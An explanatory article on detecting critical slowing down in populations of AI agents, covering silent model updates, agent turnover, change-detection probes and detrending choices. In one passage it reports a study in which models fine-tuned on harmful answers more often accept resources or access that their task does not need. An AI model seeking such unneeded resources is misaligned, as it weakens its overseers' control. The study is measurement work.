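# Detecting instability when agents and model versions change faster than stability can be estimated

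## What stability indicators measure and why they assume an unchanging system

Stability indicators are statistics that people use to judge how well a system recovers from disturbances. The two most common are the variance of a measured quantity and its lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one reading and the next. Ecologists and climate scientists compute them from records of lakes, fish stocks and ocean currents because theory predicts that both rise before certain kinds of sudden collapse. The theory is general enough to cover populations of AI agents (programs in which an AI model chooses what to do next) that trade or share work with one another.

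A stability indicator compares a system's recent behaviour with its past behaviour, so it needs the system to stay the same while the readings are taken. Statisticians call such a system stationary, meaning that its statistical properties, such as mean, variance and autocorrelation, do not change over time. Populations of agents are often not stationary. Providers replace the hosted models, sometimes without notice. Agents join and leave, and the ones that stay change their strategies. Estimating stability takes time, and the population can change before the estimate is ready.

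The example from here on is an invented marketplace in which 1,000 trading agents run on 100 model endpoints. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a model to other programs. The operator records the backlog of unfilled orders every hour and wants to know whether the marketplace is losing its ability to clear the backlog after a surge.

### Recovery from a disturbance

Write x(t) for the distance of the backlog from its usual level at hour t. The simplest model of recovery is

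x(t+1) = phi · x(t) + noise

Here phi is a number between 0 and 1, the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The noise is a random shock each hour, with mean zero and variance sigma², independent of everything that came before. If a burst of activity leaves 100 extra orders and phi is 0.7, the marketplace's normal value, about 70 remain after an hour, 49 after two hours and 17 after five. With phi at 0.8, which the operator treats as a cause for concern, about 33 remain after five hours. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes 1 − phi as the proportion of the distance from equilibrium that decays at each step.

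The variance follows in two lines. Call it V. The shock at each step is independent of x(t), so the variances of the two terms add:

V(t+1) = phi² · V(t) + sigma²

If the system is stationary, V(t+1) and V(t) are the same number V, and solving for it gives

V = sigma² / (1 − phi²)

As phi nears 1, the denominator nears zero and V grows without limit, because old shocks persist while new ones add to them. (*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly omits the squares from this formula.) To find the autocorrelation, we multiply both sides of the model by x(t) and average. The noise term drops out, leaving a covariance of phi · V between neighbouring readings. Dividing by V gives phi, so lag-1 autocorrelation is an estimate of phi.

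| phi | Extra orders left from 100 after 5 hours | Hours until half are gone | Variance, in units of sigma² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 3.1 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 69 | 50.3 |

The variance depends on sigma² as well as on phi, so a rise in variance does not always mean that recovery has slowed. If the hourly shocks grew larger and sigma² rose by 42%, the variance would increase by as much as it does when phi goes from 0.7 to 0.8, but the system would recover as quickly as before.

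### Slowing down before a tipping point

If the load on the marketplace grows slowly, the agents take longer and longer to work off any excess, until at some load they no longer can and the backlog keeps growing. That load is a bifurcation, a parameter value at which a system's stable state disappears or loses its stability. The slowing recovery as the load approaches this value is called critical slowing down.

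*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard argument. It treats the load as "frozen" at its present value and considers only small deviations, each of which dies away at some rate alpha. For readings a time Δ apart, phi = exp(−alpha · Δ), so phi reaches 1 at the bifurcation, where alpha reaches zero. Most of this literature considers the fold, a bifurcation in which a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish. Near a fold, alpha shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, so the signal comes late. In the marketplace, a rise in phi from 0.7 to 0.8 takes alpha from 0.36 to 0.22 per hour. If the square-root law held the whole way, 61% of the distance that remained when phi was 0.7 would be gone. The law holds only near the bifurcation, so the 61% is only an illustration of why 0.8 is worrying.

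Many sudden shifts happen without any slowing beforehand. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) lists three kinds. A chance fluctuation can push a system out of a state that is still stable (noise-induced tipping), a single large external shock can do the same (shock-induced), or conditions can change faster than the system can follow (rate-induced). In all three, phi could stay at 0.7 until the last hour because recovery from small disturbances never weakened. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) adds crises, in which a small change in conditions makes a chaotic system suddenly lose its usual range of behaviour. In one predator-prey model of a crisis, variance fell as the collapse approached, while lag-1 autocorrelation rose.

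The indicators can also rise when there is no tipping point. A system that moves smoothly from one state to another can recover slowly along the way and then speed up again, and Boettiger and colleagues warn that the resulting rise may look identical to one that precedes a tipping point. A rise can also have causes other than slower recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that a new measuring instrument can alter both indicators. Boettner and Boers (2022) note in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise* that the usual indicators assume white noise, meaning shocks that are uncorrelated over time. If traders' surges of activity last several hours, that persistence carries over to the backlog whatever the value of phi.

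The record of stability indicators is mixed even for a natural system with a well-studied theory, such as the ocean currents of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, forecast its collapse from rising variance and autocorrelation. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found these signals in a detailed climate model up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In another simulation, reported in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, neither indicator rose consistently over various 300-year stretches before the collapse.

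### One history in place of many copies

To follow phi over time, analysts usually estimate it repeatedly with a rolling window. They compute the indicator from a fixed number of the most recent readings, then move the window forward one step and compute it again. Dakos and colleagues did this with a simulated resource, similar to a fish stock, that collapsed around step 970 as harvesting increased. With windows of 485 readings, lag-1 autocorrelation rose almost linearly until the collapse. The method works best under conditions like these, with plenty of data and one unchanging set of equations in which a single parameter drifts slowly.

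V and phi describe a distribution. The direct way to measure it would be to run thousands of copies of the marketplace with the same agents and models, stop them all at the same moment, and compare their backlogs. The analyst has only one marketplace, so they average over 500 successive hours of it instead. In a stationary system where the effects of old shocks fade, the average over time and the average across copies agree in the long run. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, points out that they need not agree in systems whose governing rules change with time, and that analysts therefore cut records from such systems into windows short enough to count as approximately stationary. Shorter windows hold fewer readings, so each estimate is less precise.

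A simulation does allow many copies of the same system. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated small communities of agents, all on the language model GPT-4o, sharing and competing for resources. Each condition was run many times, and the runs that did not collapse gave 5,320 pairs of successive population readings per condition. Lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.985 in unmodified communities, 0.993 where about half the agents had a prompt to reject benevolence, and 0.989 where the prompt rejected power. Both sets of modified communities were also closer to collapse by a separate measure, the gap between the stable population size and the size below which decline becomes self-sustaining. The gap was 5.4 and 11.2 agents respectively, against 19.0 in the unmodified communities. Small differences in autocorrelation matter this close to 1. In the phi model, an increase from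 0.985 to 0.993 lengthens the half-life of a disturbance from 46 simulated days to 99.

This is decent evidence that lag-1 autocorrelation can track fragility in a community of language-model agents. However, Zhang and colleagues could pool their runs because every agent in every run used the same model. A live population has only one history, and three problems make that history less useful as data.

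Providers replace models, sometimes without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the model behind the name deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A new model may recover from a surge at a different speed, so an estimate of phi from a window that spans the change blends two values and describes neither population. The estimate can also be wrong if the new model recovers at the same speed but keeps a different usual backlog. If the usual backlog shifts by 1.4 standard deviations halfway through a window and the analyst does not remove the shift, the estimate of phi rises from 0.7 to 0.8, even though disturbances still fade at the old rate.

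Phi can rise as agents come and go, even if no individual agent becomes less stable. The backlog is a total over all agents present, so if slow traders arrive and quick ones leave, the marketplace as a whole recovers more slowly and phi rises.

Agents also adapt their strategies. An agent that learns from last week's backlog will respond differently to this week's, and the other agents will respond to that. Phi may therefore drift, with no single date of change, because the agents are reacting to the same readings that the analyst is averaging.

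### How many readings the marketplace needs

How much this matters depends on how long a window has to be. For a long enough stationary record, the standard error of an estimated phi (the typical size of its error) is approximately

sqrt((1 − phi²) / n)

where n is the number of readings. Now let the operator compare an earlier window with a later one of the same length, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if phi has not risen and wanting an 80% chance of catching a rise from 0.7 to 0.8. The squared errors of the two estimates add, giving (0.51 + 0.36)/n. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs a true difference of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Setting 0.1 equal to 2.487 · sqrt(0.87/n) and solving gives n = 538.

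Call it 540 readings in each window. At one reading an hour that is 22 days per window, and 45 days for the pair.

This number is hard to reduce. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report a common guideline of at least 30 to 50 readings per window, but that is the minimum for computing the statistic at all. With 50 readings, the standard error at phi = 0.7 is 0.10, as large as the rise in question, and the operator would catch that rise about one time in five. Recording the backlog every minute has limited benefit because neighbouring readings then carry nearly the same information. Even continuous recording would take about 17 days per window. The variance is a worse choice because it needs roughly 760 readings for the same comparison and works only if sigma² stays constant. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.7 to 0.75, takes more than three months per window.

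If 100 endpoints change models independently, the average gap between changes anywhere in the marketplace is one hundredth of the average time an endpoint keeps its model. For that gap to match the 22-day window, each endpoint would have to keep the same model for about six years. If each endpoint changed once every two months, roughly the pace of deepseek-chat, there would be a change somewhere about every 14 hours, and a single window would contain about 37 changes.

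The method needs phi, sigma² and the usual level to stay constant, but it does not need an identical population. One endpoint carries only ten agents on average, so dozens of small replacements with opposing effects might leave all three nearly unchanged. But many endpoints can also change at once. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a notice of 8 October 2026 in which Google stated that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, a change that the model's own responses do not disclose. If 40 of the marketplace's endpoints called the older name, about 400 agents would switch models together. If a switch that large came every ten days, the operator would have 240 readings between switches, and comparing two such stretches would detect a rise in phi from 0.7 to 0.8 only about half the time, even if the switches themselves had no effect on phi.

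## Measuring how often models and agents change

A window of 540 hourly readings lasts 22.5 days. To judge whether such a window describes one population, the marketplace operator needs a list of everything that could change in that time and how often each item changes.

### What can change

At each endpoint the provider controls the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the numerical precision at which it runs them. It also controls the parts around the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any user's message), the classifiers that filter requests and replies, the tools the model can call, the amount of reasoning it may do before answering, and the routing that decides which model or machine handles a request. A change to any of these can alter how an agent trades. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it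 materially affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it, even if the weights stay the same.

The agents' owners control the rest. They choose the endpoint, write the agent's own prompt, give it tools and memory, and switch it off. Many agents may also depend on one shared file. On Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, agents with the standard set-up fetch a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and carry it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found six changes to the platform's instructions in 40 days. A redesign of the checklist in March 2026 halved the number of daily posts. This did not require replacing any agent, so the inventory needs an entry for every shared file or service.

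Providers disclose only some of the information needed to track model changes. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to assess the public documentation and programming interfaces of nine model providers. All nine offer versioned model names, such as dated ones. Most also offer aliases, which are general names, such as deepseek-chat, that the provider can point at newer versions. Only two providers publish which fixed snapshot each alias currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify which model is answering them.

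The same model can also differ between hosts, the companies that serve models made by others. Of seven hosts on the Scorecard, only Together AI states the numerical precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4 format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Replicate has the best arrangement for an inventory because it labels every deployment with a hash of its contents. A user who has noted the hash can later check that the deployment hasn't changed.

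Calling a dated snapshot instead of an alias removes the most obvious source of turnover, but not every source. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports a test in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 decided how much to invest in a startup whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, under the same dated name, the model's pattern of preferences was significantly different. OpenAI says that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic promises that its pinned versions stay fixed, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

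### Log-probability tracking

Since disclosure is incomplete, the operator has to send test requests and look for changes in the replies. The cheapest method uses the probabilities behind a reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares these logarithms between two dates as follows.

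1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities that come with it. Repeat this to collect a batch of replies.
2. Collect a second batch of the same size at a later date.
3. For each token, average its log-probability within each batch. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
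5. Mix the two batches, split the mixture at random into two new batches, and recompute S. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S comes out at least as large as the original.

The last step is a permutation test, which accounts for noise in the log-probabilities. They fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because other requests on the same server affect the calculation. If nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which batch a reply came from, so the random splits show how large S becomes through noise alone.

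Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. The alterations ranged from a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) to removing all the weights. The method reached an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the probability that a comparison involving a real change scores higher than one without a change, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly testing would cost $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices. A rival method based on 100 algebra questions reached an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

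They then tracked 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 readings with the next and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint-year, all but three of them in open-weight models. Nobody confirmed the changes, although one host, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly.

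The rate varied a lot by provider. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, and OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years across 19 endpoints. This is good evidence that OpenAI's endpoints changed less often, but their true rate could be above zero. If changes happen at random, a true rate of 0.43 a year would produce no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years one time in twenty.

The main limit is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The method also uses only the first token, so it could miss a setting that shortens long replies. It is worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model very little. The strict flagging rule probably misses real changes too, especially those that a provider phases in over several days, because it compares each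 stretch only with its neighbour.

### Border-input tracking

A second method needs only the text of the reply. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, and for most prompts the first token is the same every time. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny fluctuations in the calculation decide between them, and the first token varies between requests. Even a slight change to the weights is likely to break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

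In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call such prompts border inputs. To find them, they send a large number of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that yield more than one first token. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. At every later check, they send each of the five prompts three times and compare the replies with the reference, using a distance that runs from 0 (the same tokens in the same proportions) to 1 (no token in common). If a prompt's replies were evenly split between two tokens and now contain only one of them, the distance is 0.5.

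On altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 per endpoint per year, again for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also used only reply text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

In live use, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

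The four-day rule removes random blips, but it also discards any real change that the provider reverses within four days and any change in the first or last four days of monitoring. Some endpoints have no border inputs that a cheap search can find. In a later survey of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one. The method fails when a host hides the model's reasoning, because the operator can't see the first token. Border inputs also differ between models, so each endpoint needs its own search. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints and keeps a running total of evidence, so the operator can check continuously and stop at any time.

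Both methods test only the provider's side. If an owner rewrites an agent's prompt or removes one of its tools, a test request sent straight to the endpoint will not show the change. The operator should also read the providers' contracts before testing, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

### When a detected change makes no difference to behaviour

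These probes can detect changes that no trader would notice. At one endpoint in the log-probability study, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had changed how it converts tokens to text. *AgentProv* (2026) compares tests of text and actions at nine hosted endpoints. Two tests based on reply text found a departure from the reference model at eight and seven endpoints, while a test based on which tools the model chose to call found one at only two. The tool-choice test is the most relevant of the three for a marketplace, because agents affect it through the orders they place.

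Anyone testing behaviour must decide how large a shift counts as real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by calibrating its test. One of its question sets measures self-interest, using 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task does not require. A second AI model labels the answers, and the score is the percentage in which the first model declines.

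The first check is a null test, in which each version of a model answers every question twice and the two scores should differ only by chance. Across 40 versions the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for two of them, as many as chance predicts. For the second check, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on 6,000 answers to medical questions and made a chosen share of them subtly harmful, so that he knew how strong each disturbance was. He also reports the smallest drift, 2.8 standard errors, that the test would detect 80% of the time. For the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B this was about 3 points with reasoning switched on and 8 with it off.

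The results depended heavily on that switch. The figures below are changes in the self-interest score, in percentage points, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The weights of the model trained on 75% harmful answers have certainly changed, and a sufficiently sensitive probe would show that. But an operator whose agents all reason before acting would detect no change in self-interest. If the owners later turned reasoning off to save money, the same weights would score 30 points lower. So the reasoning setting belongs in the inventory, and a behavioural test applies only to the setting in which the operator runs it. Kaplan used two small models and deliberately made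 them drift, so the size of the effect in commercial updates is unknown.

The operator could build a similar test for the marketplace from recorded surges in the backlog. The operator would run the unchanged model on each surge twice to measure the noise, then run versions instructed to trade more slowly as the known doses. After a probe detects a change at an endpoint, the operator would run the new model on the same surges to learn whether it clears orders at a different speed.

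### The chance of a window without changes

At 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, a marketplace of 100 endpoints would average 5.3 model changes in a 22.5-day window (6.16 endpoint-years × 0.86). If the changes are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the number in a window follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no model changes is then exp(−5.3), or about 0.5%, which is roughly one window in 200. For half of the windows to have no model changes, the marketplace would have to shrink to 13 endpoints.

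The border-input study implies a higher rate. It found eight changed endpoints among 53 monitored for 23 days, or 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, which would mean about 15 changes in the marketplace's window. Chance may explain part of the gap, since eight events in 3.3 endpoint-years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.7, and 37 events in 42.8 endpoint-years with 0.6 to 1.2. The border-input study also monitored cheap endpoints, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens, while 19 of the endpoints in the log-probability study belonged to OpenAI and showed no changes. Without those 19, the log-probability rate rises to 1.03. The flagging rules differ as well, and the 12-standard-deviation threshold is strict. The 0.86 figure is therefore best treated as a low estimate for a marketplace that runs mostly on cheap hosted models.

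The weakest assumption in the calculation is that changes are independent. After Together AI redirected one DeepSeek model in January 2026, two other hosts showed changes in the same model, and Chauvin and colleagues suspect a similar swap. If changes in the marketplace always hit ten endpoints at a time, the 5.3 changes per window would arrive in 0.53 events on average, and the chance of a window with no changes would rise from 0.5% to 59%. But each event would alter about 100 agents at once.

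### Releases and migrations

The rates so far cover changes made without a change of name. Owners also move their agents to new models, the supply of which has grown quickly. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six between the start of 2026 and 22 September, a combined average of one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Releases within a single product line were less frequent, with 57 days between Claude Opus 4.8 and 5, and 60 days between 5 and 5.5.

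Releases also bunch together. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) describes a week in September 2026 when Anthropic released new models on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday. But a release does not by itself change an endpoint. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash that Wednesday and redirected requests for the previous version to it five weeks later.

An endpoint also changes when its owner switches models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports usage data from the hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of a model at six weeks, with most traffic on models less than two months old. If each endpoint in the marketplace had a constant chance of migrating, with a half-life of six weeks, 31 of the 100 would move to another model within one window, about six times the number of changes expected from the log-probability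 study. Owners migrate on purpose, so the operator can at least ask them for the dates.

### How long agents stay

Published lifetimes of deployed agents vary greatly with the agents' purpose. Coding agents that run automatically inside software projects have some of the longest. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched the history of more than 196,000 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found such agents in 6,345. They estimate that 10% of these projects drop their agents within one month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Departures also cluster here, as when 32 related projects for the programming language R stopped using their agents on the same day, 13 September 2026. The figures understate turnover, because a project that replaces one agent with another counts as having kept its agents.

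Moltbook is at the other extreme. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) followed accounts there for the network's first twelve days. The median time between an account's first and last visible action was 2.48 minutes, and only 13.1% of accounts remained active for 72 hours. Real lifetimes were somewhat longer, because the data exclude replies to comments and accounts that joined late had little time to be observed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, over 40 days, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions dropped out, while the number active per day grew from about 200 to more than 15,000.

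Counts of registered agents are a poor substitute for such measurements. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on public blockchains, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted about 32,000 registrations on Ethereum and 51,000 on Base by 13 May 2026. Only 29.3% of those on Ethereum and 26.9% of those on Base had a valid registration file. An operator who counted every registration as a new agent would overestimate the number of new agents more than threefold on both chains.

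Trading agents with money at stake probably resemble the coding agents more than the Moltbook accounts. At the coding agents' rates, the marketplace would lose between 36 and 75 of its 1,000 agents per window, with the higher number applying if most had arrived recently. At Moltbook's rates, hardly any of the agents present at the start of a window would remain at the end. The operator can replace these guesses with measurements, because the marketplace's order records show when each agent first and last traded.

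### How much the changes can move the aggregate

A window with five model changes may still be usable. With phi at 0.7, the marketplace clears 30% of any excess backlog per hour. Suppose all 1,000 agents contribute equally. The 5.3 endpoints that change in a window serve about 53 agents. Even if all of those agents stopped clearing orders, the hourly share would fall only from 30% to 28.4%, and phi would rise from 0.70 to about 0.716. The standard error of phi with 540 readings is 0.031, so the operator could not detect the difference. Most updates will have a much smaller effect, and some will make agents clear orders faster.

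Simultaneous changes are more dangerous. If 40 endpoints follow the same redirect and their 400 agents each become a quarter slower, phi goes to 0.73 in a single step, a change of about one standard error. Unequal agents are also a problem. A few agents may handle much of a marketplace's volume, just as a small minority of accounts wrote most of the posts on Moltbook. If the agents on one endpoint clear a fifth of all orders, an update that halves their speed affects phi as much as losing ten average endpoints. The operator should therefore weight each entry in the inventory by the order volume that depends on it, and put the most effort into probing the endpoints with the highest weights.

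## Choosing a window length and a way of removing trends

Before estimating phi, the operator must choose the window length in hours and a way to remove slow movements of the backlog (detrending). Both choices depend on assumptions about how long the marketplace stays the same. An operator who picks a 540-hour window assumes that phi and the size of the shocks stay constant for 22.5 days. An operator who subtracts a smoothed curve from the record also assumes that the curve follows changes in the usual backlog and that the faster movements left over are fluctuations around it.

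Longer windows give more precise estimates, but the data within them are less likely to be stationary, so *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) advises trying a reasonable range of lengths. Du Plessis and colleagues add that a window must be short enough to leave a series of estimates that could show a trend.

### The usual recipe

Many analyses follow the method that Dakos and colleagues applied to their simulated resource. They used Gaussian smoothing to fit a curve to the 970 readings before the collapse. Each point on the curve is an average of the readings around it, weighted by a bell-shaped function so that nearer readings count more. The bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall off, was 10% of the length of the record. They then subtracted the curve from the readings and computed lag-1 autocorrelation in a rolling window half as long as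 the record.

They summarised the result with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the indicator and time. Tau is 1 if the estimates always rise, −1 if they always fall, and near 0 if they have no consistent direction. It was 0.94 with smoothing and 0.91 without.

The recipe sets the window to half the length of the record, regardless of how long the agents stay the same. With a 45-day record of the marketplace, it gives a bandwidth of 108 hours and a window of 540 hours, which happens to be what the operator needs. With a year of data, it gives a window of six months, which would contain about 43 model changes at 0.86 changes per endpoint-year.

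It is better to base the window length on the speed of the system. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) does this for a simulated system with feedback control. It uses a window of 157 samples, or 15.7 seconds, based on the slowest natural rates of the system without control, so that each window is long enough to contain the slow dynamics. This gives a lower limit on the window length, but the upper limit has to come from the turnover inventory.

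Gaussian smoothing also has a practical problem, because it averages readings on both sides of each point and the newest reading has none after it. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) therefore uses a backward-facing moving average, which a disease surveillance system could run as the data arrive.

### What happens when the settings vary

Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, tested how much the settings matter. They used three records of past climate that end just before an abrupt change, and three climate models that they knew were heading for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. For each, they varied the window length from 25% to 75% of the record, along with the smoothing bandwidth, and computed tau for every combination.

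The settings hardly mattered for GENIE-1, one of the simpler models, which produced 37,600 yearly readings. Tau averaged 0.97 across settings, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. They mattered much more for the Greenland ice core GISP2, which had 132 readings and an average tau of 0.04. Whether phi rose or fell before the warming depended on the settings. It fell with very short bandwidths, and with long bandwidths combined with windows of half the record or more. Lenton and colleagues concluded that the record was too short for robust estimates.

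The Antarctic record from Vostok is harder to interpret. Phi rose for every window length at bandwidths of 70 or less, and fell at longer bandwidths. Lenton and colleagues could rule out the longer bandwidths because the resulting curve was visibly too stiff to follow the trend. But a second indicator of slowing, detrended fluctuation analysis, fell across the whole range of window lengths. They judged that the slowing earlier work had found before this transition was not robust.

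More data doesn't always help. The most realistic model, GENIE-2, produced 5,270 yearly readings before a known collapse, yet phi rose only if the bandwidth was longer than about a tenth of the record. With a shorter bandwidth, an analyst could have seen phi fall and missed the coming collapse. Lenton and colleagues think the cause was the simulated atmosphere, which disturbs the ocean from year to year. These disturbances die away quickly, and they dominate the estimate when the bandwidth is short. Once the team averaged the readings over five-year blocks, the rise in phi became robust.

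Averaging the data into blocks (aggregation) is a third setting. It assumes that the recovery of interest takes much longer than one block, which was true of the ocean. In the marketplace, half of an excess backlog is gone within two to three hours, so daily averages would wipe out most of the signal. A rise in hourly phi from 0.7 to 0.8 would appear in daily averages as a rise from 0.06 to 0.11, with one twenty-fourth as many readings to detect it. Averaging minute-by-minute data into hours is much safer because it removes the noise of individual orders and leaves the recovery visible.

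### Filters that are too flexible or too stiff

A flexible filter follows the record so closely that it also follows the slow fluctuations needed to estimate phi. When a surge raises the backlog for several hours, the smoothed curve rises too, and subtracting it removes part of the surge. The system then appears to recover faster than it does.

With the phi model, we can calculate exactly how much removing a trend distorts the lag-1 autocorrelation. Suppose the operator subtracts from each reading a centred moving average, which is the unweighted mean of the readings in the hours around it. The table gives the lag-1 autocorrelation of the remainder in a long record.

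| Width of the moving average | Result if phi is 0.7 | Result if phi is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 9 hours | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 25 hours | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 169 hours | 0.69 | 0.79 |

With the 25-hour average, a marketplace that has reached the worrying value of 0.8 produces an estimate of 0.68, which looks healthier than normal. The 9-hour average shrinks the whole rise to 0.04. A five-sample average suited the control system in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, but a five-hour average would leave no measurable rise here.

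When Dakos and colleagues tried small bandwidths, the trend in the standard deviation also turned negative, probably because the smoothing curve had absorbed most of the variability.

A backward-facing average of the same width does less harm because it leaves out the hours after each reading, when a surge is still fading. At 25 hours, the results are 0.69 and 0.78. But this average responds late to any change in the usual backlog.

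A stiff filter, by contrast, leaves part of the trend in the data. The remaining trend makes neighbouring hours more alike, so the estimate of phi is too high. For example, if the usual backlog rises steadily by 2.4 standard deviations over a window and the operator removes only the mean, the estimate is 0.8 when the true phi is 0.7.

Daily cycles also raise the estimate of phi. Suppose the usual backlog follows a sine wave that peaks 1.1 standard deviations above its average in the afternoon and falls as far below it at night. The estimate is again 0.8. If trading gradually became more concentrated in office hours, the estimate would rise over the months even though the agents cleared surges as quickly as ever.

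Smoothing can't remove the daily cycle without distorting phi. A moving average has to be much shorter than 24 hours to follow the cycle, and the table shows how much a nine-hour average changes phi.

All this makes a fixed alarm level risky. Global Tipping Points (2023) notes that detrending changes the absolute value of the autocorrelation, so the indicator usually cannot measure the distance to a tipping point. An operator who wants an alarm at 0.8 has to set it for one filter and keep that filter unchanged.

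### Estimating the usual level and the recovery together

*Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (Smith, Morr and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate detrending step by estimating the moving equilibrium and the speed of recovery in a single regression.

Write B(t) for the backlog itself and mu(t) for its usual level at hour t. The distance from the usual level is B(t) − mu(t), and the phi model applies to this distance:

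B(t+1) − mu(t+1) = phi · (B(t) − mu(t)) + noise

Subtracting B(t) from both sides and collecting terms gives

B(t+1) − B(t) = −lambda · B(t) + m(t) + noise

where lambda = 1 − phi and m(t) = lambda · mu(t) + (mu(t+1) − mu(t)). The left side is the change in the backlog over one hour. It depends on the present backlog, through lambda, and on a term m(t) that depends only on time.

The operator doesn't know mu(t), but often knows its shape. If the usual backlog follows a straight line or a daily cycle, so does m(t), though the cycle's height and timing differ. So the operator can regress the hourly change in backlog on the present backlog, a constant, a straight line, and sine and cosine waves with periods of 24 and 12 hours. The coefficient on the present backlog is −lambda. Smith and colleagues use at least two waves per cycle, which allows a steep morning rise and a slower evening decline.

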